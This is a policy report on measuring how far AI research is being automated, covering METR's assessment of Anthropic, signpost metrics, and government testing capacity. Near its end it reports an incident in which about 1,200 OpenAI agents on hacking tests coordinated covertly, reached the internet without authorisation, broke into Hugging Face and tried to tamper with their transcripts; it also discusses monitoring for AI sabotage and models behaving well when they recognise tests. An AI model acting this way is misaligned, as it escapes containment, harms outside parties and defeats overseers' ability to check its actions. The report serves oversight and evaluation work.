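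Adaptive regulation works best when AI spreads slowly. If harm comes mainly from how hospitals, banks and employers use AI, their regulators can watch the early uses and adjust the rules as the technology spreads. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) treat how fast capabilities improve and how fast society changes as separate disputes, so Christiano could be right about the laboratories while Narayanan and Kapoor are right about most workplaces. A yearly review might then work well for medical software but badly for the most capable models. Sarma and colleagues conclude that annual assessments will be too slow to inform decisions if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s.

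Slow adoption also does little to prevent a sharp acceleration inside an AI company. Most delays in adopting AI occur because customers have to trust a new product, buy it and change how they work. A company that uses its own model for its own research can skip nearly all of these steps.

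## Which measurements would warn that AI research is being automated?

Early signs of automated AI research would appear inside AI companies, in what their models can do, how their researchers spend their time and how the companies allocate computing power. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics for tracking these signs and consider how easily each could mislead.

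Tests of AI systems give the most warning, because a model can pass a test before a company relies on it for real work. Measures of who does the research change while automation is happening. Capability indexes change last, because they rise faster only after automation has produced better models and somebody has tested them. Many of the 14 metrics are in the last two groups, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that by the time those metrics look worrying, there may be much less time to intervene.

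### What makes a good signpost?

A good measurement gives warning early enough for a government to respond. It is hard to game, and people outside the company can see or check it. Somebody also has to decide in advance which reading counts as a warning, so that nobody can change the threshold when a model gets close to it.

Companies have reasons to make the figures look higher or lower than they are. They may publicise strong test results to attract customers and recruits, but understate how much research they have automated because they fear a government will intervene.

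Outside checking has limits too. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind them.

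Even a threshold fixed in advance can be hard to apply. OpenAI's "High" threshold for self-improvement, for example, is met if a model helps researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. Two careful evaluators could easily disagree about whether a model meets it. A similar dispute has already arisen over Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but said those models might already have crossed the threshold.

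### Tests of what AI could do

Capability tests measure how well AI systems do pieces of research work, such as fixing software, training a small model or reproducing a published paper. Success on long projects that a system plans and completes alone would be the warning sign, especially if the projects include choosing which ideas to pursue. Most existing tests cover software engineering, so they provide little evidence of how well systems make that choice.

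Test scores can overstate how close automation is, because real research has vaguer goals, slower feedback and more coordination between people than the tests do. Some test questions also leak into training data, which can inflate scores. Chan, Padarath and colleagues conclude that rising scores can show that automation is getting closer but might not show how far away it is.

Good tests also become less informative as models improve. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the set. Adding or removing one task could have moved the central estimate from about 14 hours to 8 or 20. Paying one programmer to do a 160-hour task as a human baseline would cost at least $8,000, and many qualified programmers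 would have to quit their jobs to do it.

Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a judgement task in METR's November update, according to Newsroom America. Rapid improvement on such tasks would be more informative than another programming record, because judgement is one of the parts of research that have been hardest to automate.

Controlled trials can measure what people add to the work of AI, which a test of AI alone leaves out. Researchers give the same work to people, to AI systems and to teams of both. If the mixed teams do best, people still contribute something. If AI alone does as well as the mixed teams, a company has much less reason to keep people involved. The result depends heavily on how skilled the people are and on whether they supervise the AI or work beside it. Such trials are also expensive, so companies often ask their staff instead.

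### How well do people judge their own speed-up?

A staff survey is cheap and can cover every kind of research, but people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. The best-known evidence is METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task.

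The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, AI had increased their working time by 19%. Economists had predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

Those tools are long out of date, so the slowdown is not a finding about current AI. METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the ten who returned from the first trial took 18% less time and the 47 newcomers took 4% less, though neither estimate was precise enough to rule out zero effect.

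The true speed-up was probably larger, because AI had become useful enough to affect who took part and which tasks they submitted. Some programmers refused to join if they had to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. Lower pay may also have discouraged people from taking part, and programmers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Such trials become harder to run as AI becomes more useful, which is also when their results matter more. METR regards the results of this one as very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up.

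Better questions can reduce the bias in surveys. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed but between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but it might add little value to the project.

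Even the answers about value may be too high. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people gave at least two estimates of tenfold or more. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR recommends asking about value rather than speed and asking managers as well as the people using the tools.

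Company surveys have often been much cruder. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed. Surveys are more useful for comparing teams, or the same team over time. For instance, if researchers improving capabilities report much larger gains than safety researchers, safeguards may be falling behind. But people get used to their tools and expect more of them, so even a steady trend in the answers can mislead.

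### Who does the research?

A company can also measure how its work is changing, which depends less on anyone's guess about life without AI.

**Researchers' time.** Software could record how much time researchers spend writing code, designing experiments, directing AI systems and checking their output. If most of their time shifted towards directing and checking, that would be strong evidence of automation. The time spent checking would also help show whether human review was keeping up with the amount of AI-produced work. But time logs miss the hours people spend thinking away from a screen, and a change in company priorities can look like automation.

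A company could record what AI contributed to each high-stakes decision, such as approving a large training run or dividing computing power between teams. It would be a warning sign if managers routinely accepted AI recommendations without significant changes. This measure is especially valuable because setting the direction of research may be one of the last jobs left to people. Managers may prefer to understate AI's role, so these records need to be checked against a list of what AI systems are allowed to do without approval. The list is not enough by itself, because even where approval is required, it can be a formality.

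**Computing power.** A company can compare the computing power it uses to run models for its own research with what it uses to serve customers. If internal use grew much faster than customer use, AI would probably be doing more of the research. This measurement is harder to fake than a survey, since companies already track their chips closely for planning and cost control. Outsiders can estimate a company's total computing power from its spending, but not how much goes to each use. Internal use can also fall without any drop in automation, because a more efficient model can do the same research on fewer chips.

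**Spending and staff.** The capital share, the percentage of research spending that goes on computing, should rise as AI replaces staff, but it can also rise because chips become more expensive. A company that spends $8 billion on computing and $2 billion on everything else has a capital share of 80%. If chip prices rise by half and it buys the same number of chips, the share reaches 86% without any automation. Headcount is easier to see from outside, through job listings and professional profiles, but it probably gives a late signal. While some steps still require people, AI can make each of them more valuable, so a company may keep hiring until quite close to full automation.

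Companies could count the incidents in which an AI system sabotaged an experiment, inserted a hidden weakness into code or manipulated a test result. This count indicates how much supervision automated research needs, not how much of the research AI does. A low count is reassuring only if the monitoring works. If staff secretly instructed a model to attempt sabotage 100 times and the monitors caught 20 attempts, three recorded real incidents would suggest about fifteen in total, assuming that real attempts are as easy to spot as staged ones.

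Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend reading such measures together. If AI plays a larger role in major decisions while its work also contains more defects, the combination is much more worrying than either change alone.

Averages across all research tasks can hide where the remaining obstacles to automation are. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a list of more than sixty tasks in AI research, sorted into six categories and rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates them. A list like this can show whether AI has started to take over choosing research directions or is only getting better at programming. The ratings are Epoch AI's own judgements and the list is a first attempt, but outside evaluators could repeat the exercise with a company's private records.

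### Why is the share of code a weak signpost?

AI companies often report how much of their code AI writes. This figure is easy to collect but is a poor measure of how much faster research is going. According to a guess in an October 2025 post from Redwood Research, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI lets people easily produce a lot of code with very little value. The share also cannot rise above 100%, so it barely changes during the last stages of automation.

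Total code output is somewhat more informative. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave rise to a useful worked example. According to Kwa (2026), the company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa, a METR researcher, asked what that implied for research, using a standard economic equation:

research output = C^a × N^(1−a)

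C is the amount of code, N is the amount of other work, such as planning experiments and interpreting results, and a is the weight of coding in research. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, a is 0.5. Writing eight times as much code while doing the same amount of other work then multiplies research output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

Faster researchers still have to share the computing power for experiments, so software progress speeds up less than they do. Redwood Research's earlier estimate of this effect corresponds to raising the researchers' speed-up to the power of 0.55, so researchers who are 2.8 times as productive would make software progress only 1.8 times as fast.

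The result shrinks further if each line of the new code is less useful than a line of the old. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. The right-hand column below assumes that the same job takes 1.83 times as many lines with AI, roughly the middle of that range, and that half of the remaining code adds nothing.

| Increase in | If new code is as useful as old code | If new code is wordier and half adds nothing |
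|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 8 times | 8 times |
| Useful code | 8 times | 2.2 times |
| Each researcher's output | 2.8 times | 1.5 times |
| Pace of software progress | 1.8 times | 1.2 times |

The same eightfold rise in code could therefore mean that software progress had sped up by 80% or by 20%.

The equation allows extra code to make up for a shortage of other work, such as planning and testing. If each piece of code instead needed a fixed amount of that work, someone who used to spend half their time coding could at most double their output, even if AI wrote code instantly.

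Kwa reasonably replies that under a strict bottleneck, researchers could use only twice as much code, so they would have little reason to produce eight times as much. They do produce that much, which suggests that the extra code is useful. When Kwa varied how easily code could replace other work, the estimate stayed close to 2.8, assuming researchers divided their time sensibly. Kwa therefore thinks that coding agents alone have probably more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, though others at METR disagree.

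The assumption that people divide their time sensibly is the weak point. They may write more code than is useful, because writing code with AI can be fun and a large code count looks good to a manager. The survey answers about speed and value also suggest that people spend some of the time they save on work that matters less.

Evidence from other kinds of work suggests that bottlenecks move when one step gets faster. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites records from 22,000 programmers in 4,000 teams. Individual gains continued, but code review time, bugs per programmer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster. In *AI in Science* (2026), a survey by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, more than 600 scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, but also that their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing. An AI laboratory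 could similarly end up with far more code and ideas than it has the people or chips to test.

### Why does faster progress show up last?

Compute efficiency comes closest to measuring whether automation is improving AI software. It is the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed test score. If AI researchers were finding better methods faster, this fall should become steeper and stay that way.

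Bigger training runs can produce the same pattern, because some methods work better at larger scale. In one comparison that Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A company that only bought more chips could therefore appear to have found better algorithms.

Capability indexes are easier for outsiders to follow, but they reflect every source of progress. Epoch AI's index, for example, accelerated in 2024, roughly when reasoning models emerged, so even a sharp acceleration does not show whether AI did the research.

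Automation and acceleration may also happen at different times. AI could take over nearly every research task while one job that only people could do still limited progress. Raising the automated share of a project from 90% to 99% increases the maximum speed-up from 10 times to 100 times. These last few percentage points would barely change most of the metrics, yet they could matter more than all the earlier automation. Evaluators should therefore watch what people still do at least as closely as the share that AI has taken over.

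### A compact set of signposts

Five measures would cover the early, middle and late stages without requiring a company to report everything:

| Signpost | Reading that counts as a warning | When it appears | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private tests of long research projects | AI completes projects that would take a skilled person several weeks, including some that need judgement | Before automation | Outsiders write and regularly replace the tasks |
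| Share of research tasks automated | AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research | During automation | Outsiders rate a fixed list of tasks |
| Computing power for internal AI work | It grows twice as fast as computing power for customers for two quarters in a row | During automation | Evaluators inspect usage records |
| Major research decisions | Managers accept most AI recommendations without significant changes | During automation | Evaluators compare decisions with approval records |
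| Pace of progress | Compute efficiency or a capability index improves at twice its 2018–2024 pace for a year | After automation | Evaluators allow for larger training runs |

Sarma and colleagues suggested multiweek software projects and the 50% share as triggers for reassessing plans that assume slow progress. The doubled pace resembles a threshold in Anthropic's scaling policy, which refers to two years of 2018–2024 progress happening in one year. The compute and decision thresholds are rougher starting points, and evaluators would need to measure how much the readings normally vary before relying on them.

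Any one warning would justify an immediate review. A regulator should treat the incremental-progress assumption as failing when a company's models pass the project tests and two of the three middle signposts also show warnings at that company. The tests would show that AI can do the work, and the signposts would show that the company has begun to depend on it. The regulator should not wait for the pace of progress to double as well, because by then most of the warning time would be gone.

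If the tests missed the change, a doubled pace plus any one of the middle signposts should also count as a warning. A doubled pace alone would be weaker evidence of automation, though regulators would still have to respond faster. Measurements should cover each company separately, because an industry average could look normal while the leading company was far ahead.

Nobody has measured how much time would pass between the first warning and a sharp acceleration. It could easily be less than three years, so even a full set of warnings might come too late for ordinary rulemaking.

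Most of these readings also depend on private records. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed publishing how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it allocates computing power. It also said that outside evaluators working inside the company would monitor such figures. If a company's models pass the project tests but the company refuses to let anyone check the middle signposts, a regulator should treat the missing readings as warnings, because the regulator can no longer see the change it has to respond to.

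## How much has automation already sped up AI research?

The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which let METR study its internal records in the autumn of 2026. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the increase. The estimate is rough, and METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. The estimate also covers only "well-specified" tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result.

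### What METR did

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study ran for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and required the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time METR employees. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

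Anthropic had a stake in the result. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down. A finding of rapid progress could attract investors, but it could also make the company look careless.

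### From benchmark scores to a pace

METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they rose afterward. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that for models Anthropic had never released, METR used the date when most employees gained access. That put these models on the same timeline as the public ones.

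| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about the tasks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including secret evidence | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 both plausible |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The range in the second row is wider because nobody knows how far apart easy and hard tasks are, a problem that affects any such index.

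Suppose models took one year to go from easy tasks to medium ones and another to go from medium to hard. If the index places those tasks at 100, 115 and 144 points, progress sped up from 15 points a year to 29, or 1.9 times as fast. If the hard tasks belong at 132 points, progress sped up by only 13%. These numbers are invented, but METR found that most of the alternative assumptions it tried fitted the real data about equally well.

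METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration isn't real, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Anthropic also had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which would make the later acceleration look larger. But the baseline was not slow by historical standards. It starts in March 2024, about when Epoch AI dates the acceleration that came with reasoning models, so the new doubling comes on top of most of that earlier acceleration.

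Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unreleased models make it hard to believe Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump that left the later pace unchanged, though someone could still argue this from public models alone. Adding the latest of the unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart several ways and prefers an account that combines a substantial jump at Mythos with a rate 1.63 times the earlier one. On that account, a regulator should plan for a smaller lasting acceleration than METR's headline figure, because the jump may not recur.

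### How much of the increase comes from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase by October 2026.

If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI's help the company would be progressing at about 1.2 times its earlier pace. If the true pace is only 1.3 times the earlier one and AI's share of the increase is the same, AI has added about 24% of the earlier pace. That would be close to the speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected for 2026.

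The 80% figure is a subjective judgement that rests partly on evidence METR could not publish. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now tried far more. But another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed.

AI seems to contribute mostly by helping people do research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. But researchers described "signs of life", which suggested to METR that such contributions could come soon.

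### What METR could not see or publish

METR neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models. Anthropic could decline individual requests for data. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety work, so METR reached no conclusion on that question.

Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which an outsider would want in order to judge whether the acceleration will continue. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot check this finding themselves.

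Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to speed up their own research. The second concern is reasonable, but withholding these details means that outsiders know least about the most important methods.

METR has potential conflicts of interest. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also notes that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

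### The companies' own figures

In mid-September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of automation in its own research. In *AI is now building its own successor*, Barrett (2026) summarized both accounts as showing that AI was increasingly building the next version of itself.

In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and the estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models.

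The rise is fast, but 26% is too small to explain a doubled pace by itself. If that 26% of the work took people no time and the rest took as long as before, researchers would finish only 1.35 times as fast. Most of the speed-up would therefore have to come from AI's help with work that people still lead, which fits what METR heard in its interviews.

Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures and expects Claude to be leading the company's research by mid-2027. He considers near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. Such forecasts depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. A straight line through the February and August figures reaches about half of all research work by February 2027, while an S-shaped curve through the same two points passes 90% by then. Neither curve accounts for the possibility that the last tasks are much harder to automate than the first.

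The share of code written by AI has risen even higher at Anthropic, which reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), which draws on a securities filing, reports that the company's engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

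The company's figure for the second quarter was eight times. The square-root rule that Kwa applied to that figure would imply, for the new figure of 45, that researchers' output had risen 6.7-fold. A rise from 8 to 45 in three months is so steep that much of it is probably low-value code or a change in how the company counts.

Staff estimates have risen too. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In informal emoji polls on the company's chat system in October, the average estimate was about 12 times, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Technical workers in METR's wider survey estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected it to do so by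 2.5 a year later.

Anthropic stated in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the company was less certain in the private version, where it put the central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that it had already exceeded two. METR used figures from that version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

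OpenAI's data support a more cautious view. Naam looked at the length of real research tasks at OpenAI that AI completes 80% of the time. From June to October 2026, that length grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's benchmark predicted. Real use may lag behind what the models can do, because it also depends on which tasks staff hand over. Still, if AI were taking over whole research projects at OpenAI as quickly as the benchmark trend implies, the length should have grown faster.

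### When the tests run out

A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so it can no longer measure improvement. Suppose a model has even odds of answering each question correctly on a 100-question test, and each ten-point gain in ability multiplies those odds by nine. After total gains of ten, twenty and thirty points, its expected scores are 90, 98.8 and 99.9. The model has improved by the same amount each time, but its score appears to have stopped rising. If the last gain had been twenty points instead of ten, its expected score would be only about a tenth of a question higher.

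A signpost based on such a test fails when a regulator most needs it. The test can show that a model has passed some level of ability, but not how far past it the model is or whether progress is speeding up. A few badly written questions can also keep the score below 100, which makes it look as though the model could still improve on the test.

Anthropic's most concrete tests had begun to saturate, so it became less confident that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research (Benzinga, 2026). METR notes that the benchmarks behind the AECI are increasingly saturated too, so the index may become less reliable just as more people rely on it.

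For its update of 20 November, METR tried to address the problem early: Kinniment and colleagues tested public models on much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities kept improving exponentially, while models remained weaker at judgement than at coding.

Coding suits trial-and-error training better, because a computer can check the result. In one test that Anthropic repeats with each release, a model has to make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

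AI's ability to choose what to work on is harder to check, and the results are mixed. METR's staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful, but Anthropic saw some progress. It took 129 moments when a researcher had led a session off course and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human choice was poor, so the increase between models is more informative than either percentage. Suggesting a better next step is also much easier than designing a whole project.

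A score stuck at zero can also hide progress, unless graders give partial credit, for example for picking a worthwhile question. Once a test saturates, a flat score doesn't show that progress has slowed, so a regulator should record the result as missing until evaluators have built a harder test.

### Could the acceleration feed on itself?

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, calls it the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. In Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the argument starts from the gap between overall progress and the speed of the people doing the research:

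1. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better software. If larger runs supplied between a third and half of the earlier growth and have not sped up, software has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widens this to between 2 and 3, partly because AI may not account for the whole increase.
2. Better software requires computing power for experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, researchers' speed-up has to be the square of the software speed-up, or between 4 and 9 times.
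3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so after several months the required speed-up is higher, perhaps 10 times.

A tenfold speedup would mean Anthropic's researchers do ten days of work each day, which roughly matches the 12-fold speedup in the October polls. Cotra argues that better models could speed the researchers up further, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz reads the evidence the same way and puts progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid automation.

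The tenfold figure is sensitive to the estimate of how much overall progress has sped up. If overall progress is 1.4 times as fast, as in METR's analysis with all developers, and larger training runs supplied a third of the earlier growth, software is improving 1.6 times as fast, which requires a speed-up for researchers of only about 2.6 times. In April, Redwood Research considered even a fourfold speed-up very unlikely. Models improved a good deal between April and October, so the two views don't necessarily conflict, but a tenfold speed-up would be a very large change in six months.

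Even if the pace of software progress has doubled, it could still fall back, because faster progress makes the remaining ideas get harder to find more quickly. Suppose both exponents in the standard equation for research progress are 1, and software quality and research input had each been growing threefold a year. If AI then doubles the research input once and its help never improves again, software progress doubles at first, but slows to 1.4 times the old pace after six months, 1.2 times after a year, and 1.06 times after two years.

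To keep software progress at twice the old pace, AI's contribution to research input would have to triple every year, on top of the usual growth in staff and chips. If labour is half of that input, the speed-up of researchers would have to grow ninefold a year. The speed-up reported in Anthropic's polls rose from 4 times in March to 12 times in October, a rate of about 6.6-fold a year. The polls used different methods, so the comparison is very weak evidence, but a series of polls using the same method would help show whether AI's help was growing fast enough to sustain the pace.

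In an intelligence explosion, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, so a sustained doubling of the pace of progress is not enough. METR fitted a single rate to the whole period since October 2025, so its headline estimate does not show whether the pace was still rising at the end. The estimate also does not measure r, the returns to research effort, and the pace can double temporarily with r well below 1 if AI helps researchers enough. The evidence from Anthropic makes an explosion more plausible than it was a year earlier, mainly because it suggests that AI can already speed up research despite limited computing power for experiments. The unpublished evidence on bottlenecks would be more informative about whether that can continue.

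### What a doubled pace means for regulators

Regulation can fall badly behind even without an intelligence explosion. If AI progress is 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before, the range METR considers plausible, a three-year regulatory response would span about four to nine years of progress at the earlier pace. A six-month response would span at most a year and a half. The assumption of incremental progress therefore looks doubtful for ordinary rulemaking, but it may still hold for the fastest procedures, such as an EU delegated act.

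One signpost for automated research, the pace of progress, is at or near its warning level. Claude leads an estimated share of about 25% of research, below the 50% warning level, and results on METR's judgement tasks don't suggest that AI can run long projects alone. The readings for computing power and major research decisions are not public. One warning is enough to justify an immediate review of existing rules, but not to conclude that automation has spread throughout the company's research.

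The assessment also weakens the assumption that progress is visible. The faster trend began around October 2025, and METR published its estimate thirteen months later. At the doubled pace, AI made more progress in those months than it would have made in two years at the earlier rate. Analysts had suspected an acceleration since Mythos Preview in April, but they could not distinguish it from a single jump until METR added unreleased Anthropic models, which it could do only because Anthropic had invited it in.

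## What technical capacity can governments keep ready?

A government that does not want to depend on a company's invitation, as METR did at Anthropic, needs its own staff, access and equipment in place before the next change happens. The government pays for this capacity while progress still looks gradual, in case it isn't.

A standing team shortens detection and analysis, the parts of the response time that money and staff can most easily reduce. It does little to shorten comment periods, lawsuits or construction, so its value depends on the legal route that follows. In the earlier three-year example, detection and analysis took 15 months and everything else took 21. Suppose a standing team cuts the 15 months to six weeks, and an emergency order cuts the 21 months for decision, legal process and compliance to one.

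| Legal route | Response time without a standing team | Response time with one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | 36 months | 22.5 months |
| Emergency order | 16 months | 2.5 months |

The team saves 13.5 months on either route, but an ordinary rule still takes almost two years. A government with emergency powers and no team could act within a month, but it would first spend more than a year working out what to do.

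### Which parts take longest to build?

A useful team needs expert staff, access to unreleased models, computing power, secure places to work, and practised procedures. Computing power is probably the quickest to get, since a government can rent it. Evaluators may not need their own computing power to test an unreleased model. When Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, starts work at OpenAI in December 2026, OpenAI will pay for the computing and supply the devices, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

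Access takes longer, even when the company is willing. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and announced on 15 October that a METR team had started (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026), and Transluce begins work about twelve weeks after Altman's promise. Both companies had volunteered, and several of the evaluators had worked with them before. A government that started from nothing, or with a reluctant company, should expect to wait longer.

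A testing body needs secure premises because it collects information that thieves want. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Evaluators can avoid part of this problem by working on the AI company's own systems, which is one argument for embedded assessments. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams, Kara and colleagues, 2026) uses this term for assessments in which independent evaluators get roughly the same access to systems, staff and private information as employees doing similar risk work.

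Expert staff probably take the longest to put in place. They have to understand how models work and how a test can mislead, for example when a model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested. METR's first full year of operation was 2023, so the team it sent to Anthropic could draw on more than three years of practice.

An incident at OpenAI in 2026 showed what can happen when evaluators have too little access and too few people. According to Chan and colleagues, the company ran roughly 1,200 internal AI agents on hacking tests, with each agent supposedly isolated from the others. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their actions.

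METR investigated afterwards, but according to Charnock and colleagues, its evaluators could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to analyze that they had to give a substantial part of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable. A larger team might have managed without the agents, but extra staff would not have given METR the missing data.

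It also matters when evaluators get access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo tests models for deceptive behaviour and sells its services partly on this argument, but the point holds for any risk that comes from a company's own use of a model, because that use may begin months before a pre-release test.

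### The British, American and European testing bodies

The UK AI Security Institute is the best-known government testing body. The British government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In 2025 it reported more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. It has tested several leading models before their release, but AI companies take part voluntarily, and the institute has no legal power to demand access to a model or delay its release.

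The EU AI Office has stronger legal powers but less specialised staff. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, require access to it (including the source code) and appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them worked on research funding, industrial policy and other parts of the Act. The office also gets technical assistance from METR, a partner of the British institute.

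The American body, part of the Commerce Department, has been renamed twice in three years. It was first the US AI Safety Institute, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Kornbluh puts its budget at about $10 million a year and describes its new testing regime as secret and voluntary. Lawfare reported that, under a June 2026 executive order, the government seeks access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That could catch a jump in capabilities before a model reaches the public, but it comes too late for risks from developers' internal use.

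| Body | Budget | Staff | Access to unreleased models | Legal power over companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year (2025) | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | Voluntary | None |
| CAISSI (US) | About $10 million a year | A very small team with no permanent leader | Voluntary | None of its own |
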